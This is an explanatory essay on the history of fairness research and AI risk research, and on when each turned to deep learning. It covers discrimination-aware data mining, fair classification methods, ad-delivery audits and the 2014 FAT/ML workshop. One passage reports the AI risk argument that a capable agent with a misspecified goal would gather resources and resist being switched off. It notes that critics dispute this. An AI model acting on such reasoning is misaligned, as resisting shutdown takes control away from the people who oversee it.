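# Fairness researchers, AI risk researchers and when each turned to deep learning

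## The two research communities and the question of timing

Fairness researchers study discrimination, opacity and accountability in decisions that computers make or help to make, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. AI risk researchers study how future, very capable AI could escape human intentions or control. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) notes that both fields took shape from the mid-2010s, while organisations were starting to adopt AI. Over the same years deep learning, once the speciality of a few laboratories, became the basis of most work in AI. When did each group begin to work on deep learning, and why then?

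### Learned scores and neural networks

A classifier is a program that assigns a case to a category or gives it a score. A programmer can write the rule it uses by hand, or a computer can derive the rule from past examples, which is called machine learning.

Take an invented lender with records on a few thousand past borrowers. For each one the lender knows how many payments the borrower had missed in the previous year, how long the borrower had held the same job, and whether the borrower repaid. A simple classifier combines the first two facts:

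score = a + b × (missed payments) + c × (years in job)

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) then turns the score into a probability of repayment between 0 and 1. Learning means finding good values for a, b and c, which are called weights or parameters. The computer starts with arbitrary values, then repeatedly compares its predictions with what the borrowers did and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Suppose it ends with a = 1, b = −0.8 and c = 0.3. An applicant with two missed payments and one year in the job scores 1 − 1.6 + 0.3 = −0.3, which gives a 43% chance of repaying. An applicant with no missed payments and four years in the job scores 2.2, which gives a 90% chance. With a 50% cut-off, the lender rejects the first applicant and lends to the second.

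The weight c will lower women's scores more often than men's, even though nobody gave the program information about sex. People who have recently returned from raising children tend to have few years in their present job, and most of them are women.

A neural network chains many such sums together. Each unit in the first layer takes its own weighted sum of the inputs and, commonly, passes the result on only if it is above zero. The units in the next layer take weighted sums of those results, and so on up to the final score. Without the cut-off, all the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, no more flexible than the lender's formula. With it, a unit can learn to respond only to applicants who have both missed payments and changed jobs lately, a combination that the simple formula cannot single out. Training nudges the weights as before, but the computer has to trace the error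 back through the layers to work out how to change each one. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers.

The lender's rule has three weights, and a loan officer could tell from them why an applicant failed. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million weights, which nobody can read that way.

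### Five dates

That network, now known as AlexNet, is the usual starting point for the modern history of deep learning. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. On test images, its five best guesses missed the right class 18.9% of the time, considerably better than any earlier method. AlexNet won the main image-recognition competition in the autumn of 2012, and within a few years nearly everyone in image recognition had switched to deep networks. Neural networks are decades older, but before late 2012 a researcher who worried about machine learning could ignore them without seeming odd. AlexNet's result is therefore a fair point from which to measure how long each community took to turn to deep learning.

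In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec. They trained a small network to predict words from their neighbours in a text, then kept the weights, which gave them a list of a few hundred numbers for each word. Words that people use in similar ways have similar numbers. Word2vec is a neural network, but not a deep one, since it has a single layer between input and output. Programmers built its lists of numbers into much other software.

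Late in 2013 DeepMind, a London company, described a network that had learned to play seven Atari video games using only the screen's pixels and the score. A fuller account, covering 49 games, appeared in *Nature* in February 2015. These networks used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward (here, points) and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The result was an agent, a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, whereas AlexNet only labelled pictures. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined deep networks with a search through possible moves, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one.

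OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. GPT-2 is a language model, a network trained to continue any text a user gives it, and its largest version has 1.5 billion weights.

### Who the researchers were and what they feared

Fairness researchers came from several disciplines from the start. Their first dedicated workshop, FAT/ML (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning), took place in December 2014 at NIPS, the same conference where Krizhevsky and colleagues had presented AlexNet two years before. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who attended, reported on her blog, in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), that people from law, computer science and policy had come together there. O'Neil had left a job at the company Intent Media in 2011 to study these questions, and as far as she knew they were then on nobody else's radar.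 (A few data-mining researchers had in fact been publishing on discrimination since 2008.)

Many in this group held ordinary academic or industrial posts, and some held both. Hanna Wallach, who spoke on the subject at NIPS in 2014, worked at Microsoft in New York and taught at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to Microsoft's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015). By February 2018 the community had its own conference, first called FAT* and now FAccT. Its organisers expected more than 450 people at New York University's law school (FAT*, 2018). The community remained interdisciplinary, though computing was the largest part. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues read the 224 papers from the conference's first four years and classed 61% as science and engineering, 30% as humanities, social science or arts, and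 10% as law, with some papers in more than one class.

The harm that fairness researchers feared was already possible with the lender's three weights. *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Hardt and Barocas's announcement of the 2014 workshop, described growing anxiety about consequential decisions in commerce, employment, health care, education and policing. It cited a review of big data that President Obama had ordered that year. The review warned that such decisions could have discriminatory effects even when nobody meant to discriminate.

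AI risk researchers had different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. People joined them from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how these overlapping communities spread ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research papers. Much of this happened outside universities. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the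 news site Transformer, this separation freed the researchers from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

Paul Christiano's early career gives some idea of how people entered the field. He had been active since 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and by 2013 was doing significant research on alignment, which means getting an AI's goals to match what people want. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives this account in his critical history *What just happened?*

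This group feared superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Their argument starts with an agent whose makers have specified its goal slightly wrong. Whatever the goal, the agent will do better at it with more resources and worse if somebody switches it off. So a capable enough agent has reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, even without malice, and a slight error in the goal becomes a conflict that people could lose. Critics dispute every step of this argument. It matters for the question of timing because it applies to any sufficiently capable agent, whether built from neural networks or from something not yet invented.

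So neither fear depended on deep learning. A fairness researcher could spend years on formulas like the lender's, and an AI risk researcher could spend them on the mathematics of idealised agents, and both would be studying exactly what worried them.

Many people now call the second group's field "AI safety", but the meaning of that name is disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish a broad conception, which includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, from a narrower one centred on catastrophes from future systems. On a third conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. They argue for the broad conception, but show that many researchers and organisations act as if the narrow one were true. Much fairness research is AI safety research on the broad conception, so "AI risk researchers" is a clearer name for the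 second group.

The two groups also overlap somewhat. Roytburg and Miller studied papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, but that about half of the authors with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both fields. The groups are probably easier to tell apart in the mid-2010s, when each was small enough to have a short list of founders and meeting places.

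### The claim about deployed systems

The two descriptions could suggest that fairness researchers encountered deep learning sooner because they studied systems in use, while AI risk researchers studied superintelligence, which did not exist.

The contrast in this claim has respectable support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analysed 3,555 papers and found that AI ethics, the wider field to which fairness research belongs, has long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, whereas AI safety has mostly taken an "anticipatory approach". Bo and colleagues likewise write that AI ethics gained momentum once deployed systems began causing visible, documented harm. These findings describe what each field studied, but they don't establish which field turned to neural networks first, or why.

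The claim is true only if fairness researchers turned to deep learning first, and did so because of the systems they studied. This explanation requires that the systems in use contained neural networks. A deployed system is one in real use that affects people outside the laboratory, which can include the lender's formula. A researcher who studied only such formulas could stay close to practice for a decade without ever working on a neural network.

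The claim also leaves out research models, which are trained systems that people can experiment on but that serve no outside users. AlexNet, the Atari players and AlphaGo were research models, neither deployed systems in this sense nor superintelligences. Anyone who wanted to study deep learning in 2014 could study a research model, whatever they thought about automated loan decisions or existential risk.

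### Three measures of engagement

Which community came first depends on whether each is dated from its first work on machine learning of any kind, including formulas with three weights, or from its first work on neural networks. Work counts as neural network research only if somebody trained, tested or analysed a network; mentioning deep learning as a future concern is not enough. Word2vec counts, although it is a shallow network. Audits, in which researchers test an existing system from outside, are harder to classify because the company that owns the system may not reveal how it works. An audit counts only if there is good evidence that the system contained a neural network.

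The remaining measure is the share of a community's output that concerns neural networks. It corrects for the fact that a first date can rest on a single paper by someone at the edge of the group. The measures can easily conflict. For example, one group might begin with simple formulas in 2005, publish a single paper on neural networks in 2013, and then return to formulas, while another ignores machine learning until 2015 and then works only on neural networks. The first group would be earlier on both dates but have the lower share in almost every year after 2015.

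Shares are also the hardest to measure, because researchers must first decide which work counts as a community's output. For AI ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took every paper from two conferences, FAccT and AIES. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an existing collection of papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 conference papers, filtered them by 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442. Their exclusion of preprints is defensible for recent years, but for the mid-2010s it would omit much of what AI risk researchers wrote, which often appeared as technical reports and forum posts.

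Laufer and colleagues coded their papers by hand for topic, research method and dataset, which comes closest to the coding needed to count neural-network papers. But their corpus starts in 2018, as does the ethics half of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's, and Roytburg and Miller's starts in 2020. The question of which community turned to deep learning first concerns 2012 to 2017. Calculating the share of neural-network papers in those years would require going through workshop programmes and MIRI's publication lists paper by paper.

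## Fair classification on benchmark data, 2008–2013

Concern about biased computer systems goes back at least to 1996, when Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum urged the designers of automatic decision systems to consider discrimination. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel et al., 2024) treats their work as the field's earliest contribution. The technical work began in 2008 among data-mining researchers, who write programs that search databases for patterns. For most of the following decade, it amounted to what *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2020) calls "a trickle of papers" each year.

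### Searching past decisions for discrimination

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, at the University of Pisa, wrote the first of these papers, *Discrimination aware data mining* (2008). They studied how to recognise discriminatory rules among the many if-then rules that data-mining programs extract from records. Each rule links a condition to an outcome, and its confidence is the share of people meeting the condition who had that outcome.

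Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini's *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, a longer version of the same work, gives a hypothetical example in which 25% of credit applicants from New York received a bad rating, but 75% of black applicants from New York did. Adding race to a rule that predicts bad ratings for New York applicants triples its confidence, or how often it is right. That ratio, 75/25 = 3, measures the extra burden on black applicants. An analyst chooses a threshold, α, and treats any rule whose ratio reaches it as discriminatory.

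The harder case is a database that does not record race. Suppose 95% of applicants from one neighbourhood received a bad rating and, according to the census, 80% of the people there are black. Even if the other 5% of applicants were all black, they would make up only 5/80, or about 6%, of the neighbourhood's black applicants. So at least 94% of the black applicants there had a bad rating, more than three times the figure for the city. This is redlining, in which a lender refuses a whole district and so refuses most of an ethnic group. A lender can do this without any data on race, so deleting the race column does not guarantee fairness.

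The Pisa group tried the method on German Credit, a public dataset that labels 1,000 bank customers as good or bad credit risks. One rule concerned women over 52 who were married, separated or divorced and wanted to buy a used car. The dataset had only three such women, and all three had a bad rating, six times the rate among used-car borrowers in general. With the minimum group size set that low, the program produced 20 million rules about potentially disadvantaged groups from 1,000 records, and some of those rules were bound to show large ratios by chance. The method can suggest where to investigate, but a high ratio in a tiny group is weak evidence that a bank discriminated.

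### Closing a gap in acceptance rates

Researchers in the Netherlands next studied how to train a classifier on biased records without reproducing the bias. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) measured discrimination as the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. In their example, an employer accepts four of five male job applicants (80%) and two of five female applicants (40%), a gap of 40 percentage points. A classifier that learned these decisions perfectly would have the same gap.

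One remedy is to relabel some of the training cases. The number of pairs to change is the gap in acceptance rates times the number of women times the number of men, divided by the total, which here is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. A preliminary classifier scores the applicants to find the most borderline pair. The strongest rejected woman scores 40% and the weakest accepted man scores 69%. Relabeling her as accepted and him as rejected gives each sex three acceptances out of five. The total is still six, which matters if the employer has only six jobs.

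Reweighing leaves the labels alone and makes some cases count for more in training. Half of the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so if sex made no difference, accepted women would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants. They are actually 20%, so each of them gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. The same calculation gives the other weights:

| Group | Applicants | Weight of each | Weighted total |
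|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted women | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Accepted men | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Rejected men | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both sexes again have three acceptances out of five.

A classifier that follows the relabelled records disagrees with the employer's original decisions in two cases out of ten, so its accuracy is 80% instead of 100%. Kamiran and Calders proved that this is the smallest possible loss if the number of acceptances stays fixed. Closing the gap then lowers a perfect classifier's accuracy by at least 2 × (share of women) × (share of men) × (gap), which here is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 20 percentage points.

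"Accuracy" here means agreement with the decisions of an employer who may have been biased, so some of the lost accuracy could be the removal of that bias. Kamiran and Calders conceded that insisting on high accuracy is debatable in such cases. The loss is harder to dismiss when the labels record facts, such as whether a borrower repaid.

Real classifiers also make errors to begin with, so they lose less accuracy when the gap between groups is reduced. One of the paper's experiments used Census Income, a public dataset better known as Adult, to predict whether each of 48,842 people earns more than $50,000 a year. A decision tree, which classifies people through a series of simple questions, predicted high incomes for men at a rate 16.48 percentage points higher than for women. Kamiran and Calders then duplicated some borderline cases and dropped others before training. The gap fell to 3.32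 points, while accuracy fell only from 86.05% to 84.3%. By their formulas, reversing predictions at random to get the same reduction would have lowered accuracy by 3 or 4 points. Changing borderline cases lowers accuracy less because the classifier is often wrong about them anyway.

They also tested whether deleting the sex column would remove the gap. On Census Income, the gap barely changed, going from 16.48 to 16.65 points. On data from the 2001 Dutch census, it fell by about half, from 34.91 to 17.92 points. Other columns can indicate a person's sex, as years in the same job did for the lender's formula.

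Calders and Sicco Verwer had meanwhile modified the classifier instead of the data. They used naive Bayes, a simple method that combines the evidence from each column as if the columns were unrelated. One version trained a separate model for each group and then balanced the two. Their reasons were partly legal. In an abstract that appears in TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020), they warned that companies that applied machine learning naively would face "huge fines" under discrimination law.

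### Similar people, similar chances

Equal acceptance rates are a form of group fairness called statistical parity, though later definitions compare groups' error rates instead. Statistical parity can hold even when individuals are treated obviously unfairly. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an employer who interviews the right proportion of minority candidates but deliberately picks unqualified ones, expecting them to fail.

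Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a definition of individual fairness to deal with such cases. Their principle is that people who are similar for the purposes of a decision should have similar chances. In symbols, for every two people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is how different people x and y are for the task, for example on a scale from 0 to 1. M(x) is the set of probabilities the classifier assigns to x's possible outcomes, and D is the distance between two such sets. If the only outcomes are a loan and a refusal, the simplest D is the difference between the two people's chances of a loan. So if d(x, y) is 0.1 and x has a 70% chance, y's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

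The lender with a 50% cut-off would fail this test. An applicant with a 49% chance of repaying is almost the same as one with a 51% chance, on any sensible measure, but the first is certain to be refused and the second is certain to get a loan. The lender could satisfy the condition by making the chance of a loan rise gradually with creditworthiness and then drawing lots. Giving everybody the same chance would also satisfy it, but would be useless to the lender. Dwork and colleagues therefore looked for the classifier that meets the condition with the smallest loss to the lender. They showed that finding it is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

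Individual fairness does not always produce group fairness. It guarantees nearly equal acceptance rates only if the two groups are distributed in nearly the same way under d. If one group has worse credit on average, and d reflects credit, the definition allows unequal rates. For cases where society wants equal rates anyway, the paper proposes "fair affirmative action", a method of imposing them while still treating similar people as similarly as possible.

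The scheme depends on d, a measure of how similar two people are, and nobody has such a measure. Dwork and colleagues said that justifying access to one was among the most challenging parts of their framework. They imagined that a regulator might impose a measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that the public could then debate and revise it. They reasonably answered the charge of impracticality by pointing out that lenders and universities already use measures of similarity, such as credit scores, which they said should be made public. But a credit score may carry the bias that d is supposed to correct. Deciding how similar a woman returning from childcare is to a man with an unbroken career already requires a view about what is fair.

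Chouldechova and Roth were still raising the objection in 2020, and thought it unclear whether individual definitions could be made practical. They described attempts to require less, for instance by relying on a judge who can point out unfair decisions without measuring how unfair they are. Group definitions, on their account, can be checked by anyone but guarantee nothing to any particular person.

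### Learned prototypes

*Fairness Through Awareness* had five authors, and three of them, Richard Zemel, Toniann Pitassi and Cynthia Dwork, later co-wrote *Learning Fair Representations*. They wanted to learn part of the similarity measure from data and to have a method that would work on new people, since the earlier method only covered a fixed set of individuals.

Zemel and colleagues replaced each person's record with a description in terms of a few prototypes, which are imaginary typical people. The program assigns each person to every prototype with some probability, higher for closer ones:

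P(prototype k | x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

where vₖ is the position of prototype k. Training adjusts the positions to serve three aims at once. Men and women, say, should on average have the same probability of belonging to each prototype. The prototypes should preserve as much of the original record as possible. And they should allow accurate predictions.

If one prototype has a 90% predicted chance of repaying and the other has 20%, a person who belongs 70% to the first and 30% to the second gets a prediction of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. When men and women have the same average membership in each prototype, they also have the same average prediction. For example, if both groups belong 60% to the first and 40% to the second on average, both have an average prediction of 62%.

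"Learning Fair Representations" tested its method on German Credit, on Adult and on the hospital records of 147,473 patients from a public prediction contest. The method brought discrimination close to zero on all three and kept accuracy fairly high. On Adult, men's and women's average membership of any prototype differed by at most 0.0027. The paper then reused the Adult prototypes, trained to predict income, to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than when predicting directly from the original records, and the gap between men and women was more than 97% smaller. So an impartial body could in principle publish one set of fair descriptions for many companies to use.

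Cerrato and colleagues credit this paper with pioneering fair representation learning, most of which now uses neural networks. The 2013 method, as its authors presented it, did not use one. They called it a clustering model, and a 2019 University of Toronto machine-learning lecture likewise compares the prototypes to the cluster centres in k-means, a standard way of sorting data into groups. One could redraw the model as a network with a single intermediate layer, because multiplying out the squared distances turns the assignment step into a set of weighted sums followed by a rescaling. But it has no stack of layers, and its authors left richer "distributed representations", the sort that neural networks learn, to future work. The paper is therefore a poor choice for dating fairness researchers' turn to deep learning.

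### Why the data did not call for deep networks

Zemel's group almost certainly knew about deep learning, since they worked at the University of Toronto, where Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had built AlexNet the year before. The kind of data they used is a likelier reason they did not adopt it. AlexNet's advantage lay in finding useful patterns in raw pixels, while Adult and German Credit are tables that describe each person with 14 and 20 facts respectively. Even in 2024, Cerrato and colleagues judged that other methods were better than neural networks on tables, or at least competitive with them.

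Fairness researchers were therefore working on machine learning by 2008, four years before AlexNet, but they were not yet studying deployed systems much. Real-world practices motivated their work. Dwork and colleagues started from a *Wall Street Journal* report that Capital One used a tracking company's 66 consumer categories to choose which credit cards to show website visitors. They used the case to illustrate their definition and did not test the company's software. Kamiran and Calders, like Zemel's group, ran their experiments on benchmark datasets, which are fixed public collections that let researchers compare methods. Some of these were already old, and Adult had been in use since at least 1996. Adult records what people earned rather than decisions about them, so its gap between men and women is a difference in income that no employer or lender had used a classifier to produce.

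Zemel and colleagues ended their paper with a short list of open problems, including how to determine how fair an existing classifier is.

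## Audits of online advertising and the first FAT/ML workshop, 2013–2014

Zemel's group had left open how to tell whether an existing classifier is fair. The problem is harder when a company keeps the classifier secret, as Google did with the software that chose its adverts. But anyone could run a search and note which adverts appeared, and researchers soon began to do this systematically.

### Adverts that hinted at an arrest

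Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, searched for her own name and saw an advert headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records about individuals but had no arrest record under her name. It did have arrest records for the names Kristen Sparrow and Kristen Lindquist, but searches for those names brought up none of its adverts. A search for Jill Foley brought up an advert that didn't mention arrests, although the company had an arrest record under that name too.

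In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney tested whether these cases were part of a pattern. She took 63 first names, nearly all from two earlier studies of the names that black and white parents gave their babies. The black-identifying names included DeShawn, Darnell and Ebony, and the white-identifying names included Geoffrey, Jill and Emma. Instant Checkmate was bidding on full names, so she looked for real people with these first names. She found professionals through searches such as "Ebony PhD", and bloggers and social media users through a people-search site, which gave her 2,184 full names. Where she could find a photograph, 88% of the people with black-identifying names looked black, and 96% of those with white-identifying names looked white.

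In September and October 2012 she searched for each name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's adverts. She cleared the browser's stored data each time so that earlier searches would not affect later ones. Instant Checkmate had more adverts in the results than any other company:

| Site | Type of name | Instant Checkmate adverts | Adverts suggesting an arrest | Share |
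|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 | 60% |
| Reuters | White-identifying | 638 | 308 | 48% |
| Google | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 | 92% |
| Google | White-identifying | 66 | 53 | 80% |

The percentages are shares of Instant Checkmate's adverts, not of all searches. On Reuters, the company's adverts were about a quarter more likely to mention an arrest if the name was black-identifying. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 times. The Google result is weaker because it includes only 66 adverts for white-identifying names. Some names did not fit the pattern, such as Dustin, a mostly white name that drew "arrest" adverts 81% of the time, and Imani, a mostly black name that drew them only 25% of the time. On Reuters, the gap was wide among the professionals (63% against 47%), but among the bloggers and social media users (57% against 51%)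 it was small enough to be due to chance.

The audit could not show who was responsible. An advertiser gave Google a name to match, a bid and one or more versions of the advert. According to Sweeney, Google's software at first showed all the versions equally often, then favoured whichever got the most clicks. If Instant Checkmate supplied the same versions for every name, and readers clicked on "Arrested?" more often when the name sounded black, the software would learn to show that version more often for such names, without anybody at either company intending it. One difficulty with this explanation is that few people search for any one private individual, so clicks would build up slowly under each name.

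Instant Checkmate could instead have supplied the arrest versions mainly for black-identifying names. Its founders denied this in a call with Sweeney in December 2012, saying they had assigned the wording by surname, not by first name. A third possibility was that Google stored some adverts for quick delivery, which favoured certain versions. Sweeney did not determine which explanation was correct, but she thought the technology could do more to prevent such effects and pointed to work on fair algorithms by Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues.

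### Simulated men and women

Besides suggesting different races, names differ in how common they are and who searches for them. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) avoided this problem in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* by simulating users. Their program, AdFisher, opened copies of Firefox with no browsing history and assigned each one a sex at random, using a settings page where Google let people view and edit its profile of them. In the main experiment, in May 2014, 500 "men" and 500 "women" visited the same 100 employment websites, then went to the *Times of India* site and recorded the adverts that Google served there. AdFisher ran ten browsers at a time and compared only browsers from the same batch, because the supply of adverts changes constantly.

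The researchers did not decide in advance what kind of difference to look for. AdFisher trained a logistic regression, a formula like the lender's, to guess from the adverts a browser had received whether it was labelled "man" or "woman". After training on 900 browsers, the formula was correct for about 93% of the other 100, compared with about half by chance. To check that this was not luck, AdFisher shuffled the labels within each batch a million times, and the formula almost never did as well on the shuffled labels.

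In the formula, the strongest signs of a "man" were two adverts for a career-coaching service that promoted executive jobs paying "$200k+". Google showed them 1,852 times to the "men" and 318 times to the "women". The browsers differed only in their gender setting, which was assigned at random, so the setting must have caused the difference. Sweeney's audit could not support as firm a conclusion about race.

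Datta and colleagues ran five experiments comparing the sexes, and only this one found a significant difference. When they repeated it in July, the two coaching adverts appeared 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 appearances went to "men", but that was too few to rule out chance. Cathy O'Neil was in the audience when Tschantz presented the work that December. On her blog, mathbabe, she asked in what sense such a finding is real when Google's software and advertisers' budgets keep changing. The experiment is good evidence that Google's system treated the sexes differently that May, but weak evidence of how the system usually behaved.

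But an audit of this kind can produce a lasting result. In another of the experiments, half the browsers visited websites about substance abuse and then saw adverts for one rehabilitation centre 3,309 times. The other browsers never saw any. Google's settings page was supposed to show users what Google had inferred about them, but it listed no interests. Three variations in July gave the same result. The centre's own site was on the list of sites to visit, so the adverts were probably due to remarketing, in which a business advertises to people who have visited its website.

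Datta and colleagues could not say whether Google, the coaching company or some interaction between advertisers was to blame for the pattern in the coaching adverts. Google allowed advertisers to target by sex, so the coaching company may have asked for men. It may also have used another trait as a stand-in for sex, or Google's software may have detected on its own that men clicked more. The researchers thought Google had more likely lost control of a vast automated system than broken its own policies. They considered the outcome unjust whatever the cause, because it could widen the pay gap, but accepted that no experiment can prove injustice.

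### The formula behind the adverts

Google already employed deep learning researchers, but the system that predicted clicks on its search adverts was a logistic regression, not a neural network, so these audits do not appear to be early fairness research on deep learning. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013), written by Google engineers, describes a model like the lender's, but with billions of weights instead of three. The inputs included the words of the search and the text of the advert, and only a few hundred of the weights applied to any one case. The system adjusted its weights as it observed new clicks and non-clicks.

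Google used these predictions, along with advertisers' bids, in an auction that decided which adverts to show. This could produce a result like AdFisher's. Suppose a simplified auction ranks adverts by the bid multiplied by the chance of a click. A coaching company bids $2 a click and a car dealer bids $1. From past clicks, the system predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women will click on the coaching advert, and that 2.5% of either sex will click on the dealer's. For a man, the coaching advert is worth 6 cents and the dealer's 2.5 cents, so every man sees the coaching advert. For a woman, the coaching advert is worth 2 cents, so every woman sees the dealer's, even though the predictions are only averages for each sex.

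The engineers knew about deep learning but decided against it. McMahan and colleagues wrote that using a single layer let them handle much more data and many more weights. They also tried dropout, a deep learning technique that ignores some inputs at random during training, but it never improved the predictions and usually made them worse. They attributed this to differences in the data. The inputs in image recognition are dense and overlapping, while theirs were mostly zeros and the record of clicks was noisy. As with Adult and German Credit, deep learning's success with photographs did not extend to this kind of data.

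Their description covers adverts on Google's own search pages, so it applies best to the half of Sweeney's audit that looked at those pages. AdFisher collected adverts from news sites, where Google may have used a different model. Still, there is no good evidence that either audit tested a neural network, so neither counts as work on deep learning. The audits brought fairness researchers much closer to deployed systems than benchmark datasets had, but the only model there is evidence for was the lender's formula, used on an enormous scale.

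### Discrimination without intent

American law gave fairness researchers a standard to measure against. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids most employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both disparate treatment, such as refusing applicants because they are women, and disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

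Under regulators' rule of thumb for disparate impact, an employer may be liable if one group's rate of good outcomes is below 80% of another's. The employer in Kamiran and Calders's example accepted 40% of women and 80% of men, a ratio of 50%, which clearly fails. Sweeney applied the same test to her results from Reuters, where black-identifying names got a neutral advert 40% of the time and white-identifying names 52% of the time, a ratio of 77%. Instant Checkmate would have narrowly failed the test in hiring, but Title VII does not cover advertising of this kind.

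*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), a law article posted online four months before the workshop, explained why the law might not offer much protection against machine learning, even in employment. An employer might train a classifier on the records of past staff and find that it rejects most women. If nobody meant to discriminate, the women's best hope would be to argue disparate impact. The employer could answer that the practice is a business necessity because the scores predict job performance. Courts and regulators have accepted that defence, and machine learning finds such predictive patterns. Unless the women had some practical way to show that the pattern was spurious, they would probably lose, even if the pattern existed only because earlier managers had held women back.

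Barocas and Selbst also did not expect a purely technical solution. They argued that there is often no obvious way to correct data distorted by past discrimination. Kamiran and Calders's relabelling avoids this difficulty only by assuming that both groups should have the same acceptance rate.

In May 2014, the Obama White House published a review of big data that recommended more "technical expertise to stop discrimination" and more research on how automated decisions could encode it. The review also warned of an "impenetrable set of algorithms". Hardt and Barocas presented the workshop as a response to these recommendations when they announced it.

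### The workshop of 12 December 2014

The two organisers had come to the subject from different directions. Moritz Hardt, then at IBM, was one of the five authors of *Fairness Through Awareness*. He also wrote an essay for general readers, *How big data is unfair*, on why machine learning is not fair by default. Solon Barocas, then at Princeton, had just written the law article with Selbst. The workshop book of NIPS (2014) lists the questions that they put to machine-learning researchers:

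- How can a classifier be accurate without discriminating, and which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful?
- How can researchers design classifiers that are flexible but easy to interpret?
- Will a classifier stay accurate once the public knows what it relies on?
- Are there practical ways to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy?

Researchers had been working on the first question since 2008. The audits began to address the fourth, and Tschantz's talk about AdFisher brought that work to the workshop. The third arises because people who know how a score works can change their behaviour to improve theirs.

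Sorelle Friedler presented a new answer to the first question, developed with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. Deleting the race column is not enough, so, according to O'Neil's account on mathbabe, they defined precisely when the remaining data no longer reveal a person's race. To meet that definition, they ranked people within each racial group, kept each person's percentile and discarded the original score.

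Suppose a test score of 80 puts a man ahead of 90% of the men who applied, and a score of 70 puts a woman ahead of 90% of the women. This method places both applicants at the 90th percentile. An employer who accepts everyone above the 80th percentile will take the top fifth of each group, so acceptance rates are equal and the order within each group does not change. O'Neil's own example was a mathematics department that wants 40% of its graduate students to be women. It would rank women and men separately and make offers from the top of each list. She called this essentially affirmative action and saw that as an advantage, because women are systematically undervalued.

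How well the method works depends on that assumption. If the test understates women's ability, a woman who scores 70 and a man who scores 80 may be equally good, and it is right to treat them alike. If the test is accurate, the method favours the weaker candidate. The method also has to use each person's sex to remove the effects of sex, which raises what Barocas and Selbst saw as a tension between two theories of discrimination law. On one theory, the law should stop institutions from classifying people by race or sex at all. On the other, it should stop some groups from being kept in an inferior position, which may require such classification.

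Other speakers focused more on accountability. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed an encrypted record that would let an institution prove it had applied the same algorithm to everyone. O'Neil pointed out that this would guarantee a fair procedure but not a fair algorithm. David Robinson and Harlan Yu, who had contributed to the White House review, described their work with policy makers and civil rights groups. Participants then discussed how to persuade legislators and concluded that they needed stories about innocent people whom an algorithm had harmed.

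Hanna Wallach was a machine-learning researcher who had moved into computational social science, the study of society with computational methods. She writes in *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences* that she organised her talk around data, questions, models and findings. She wanted social scientists to work alongside machine-learning specialists. O'Neil liked the idea but doubted that banks and funds would adopt it, since finance had no tradition of employing social scientists in this way.

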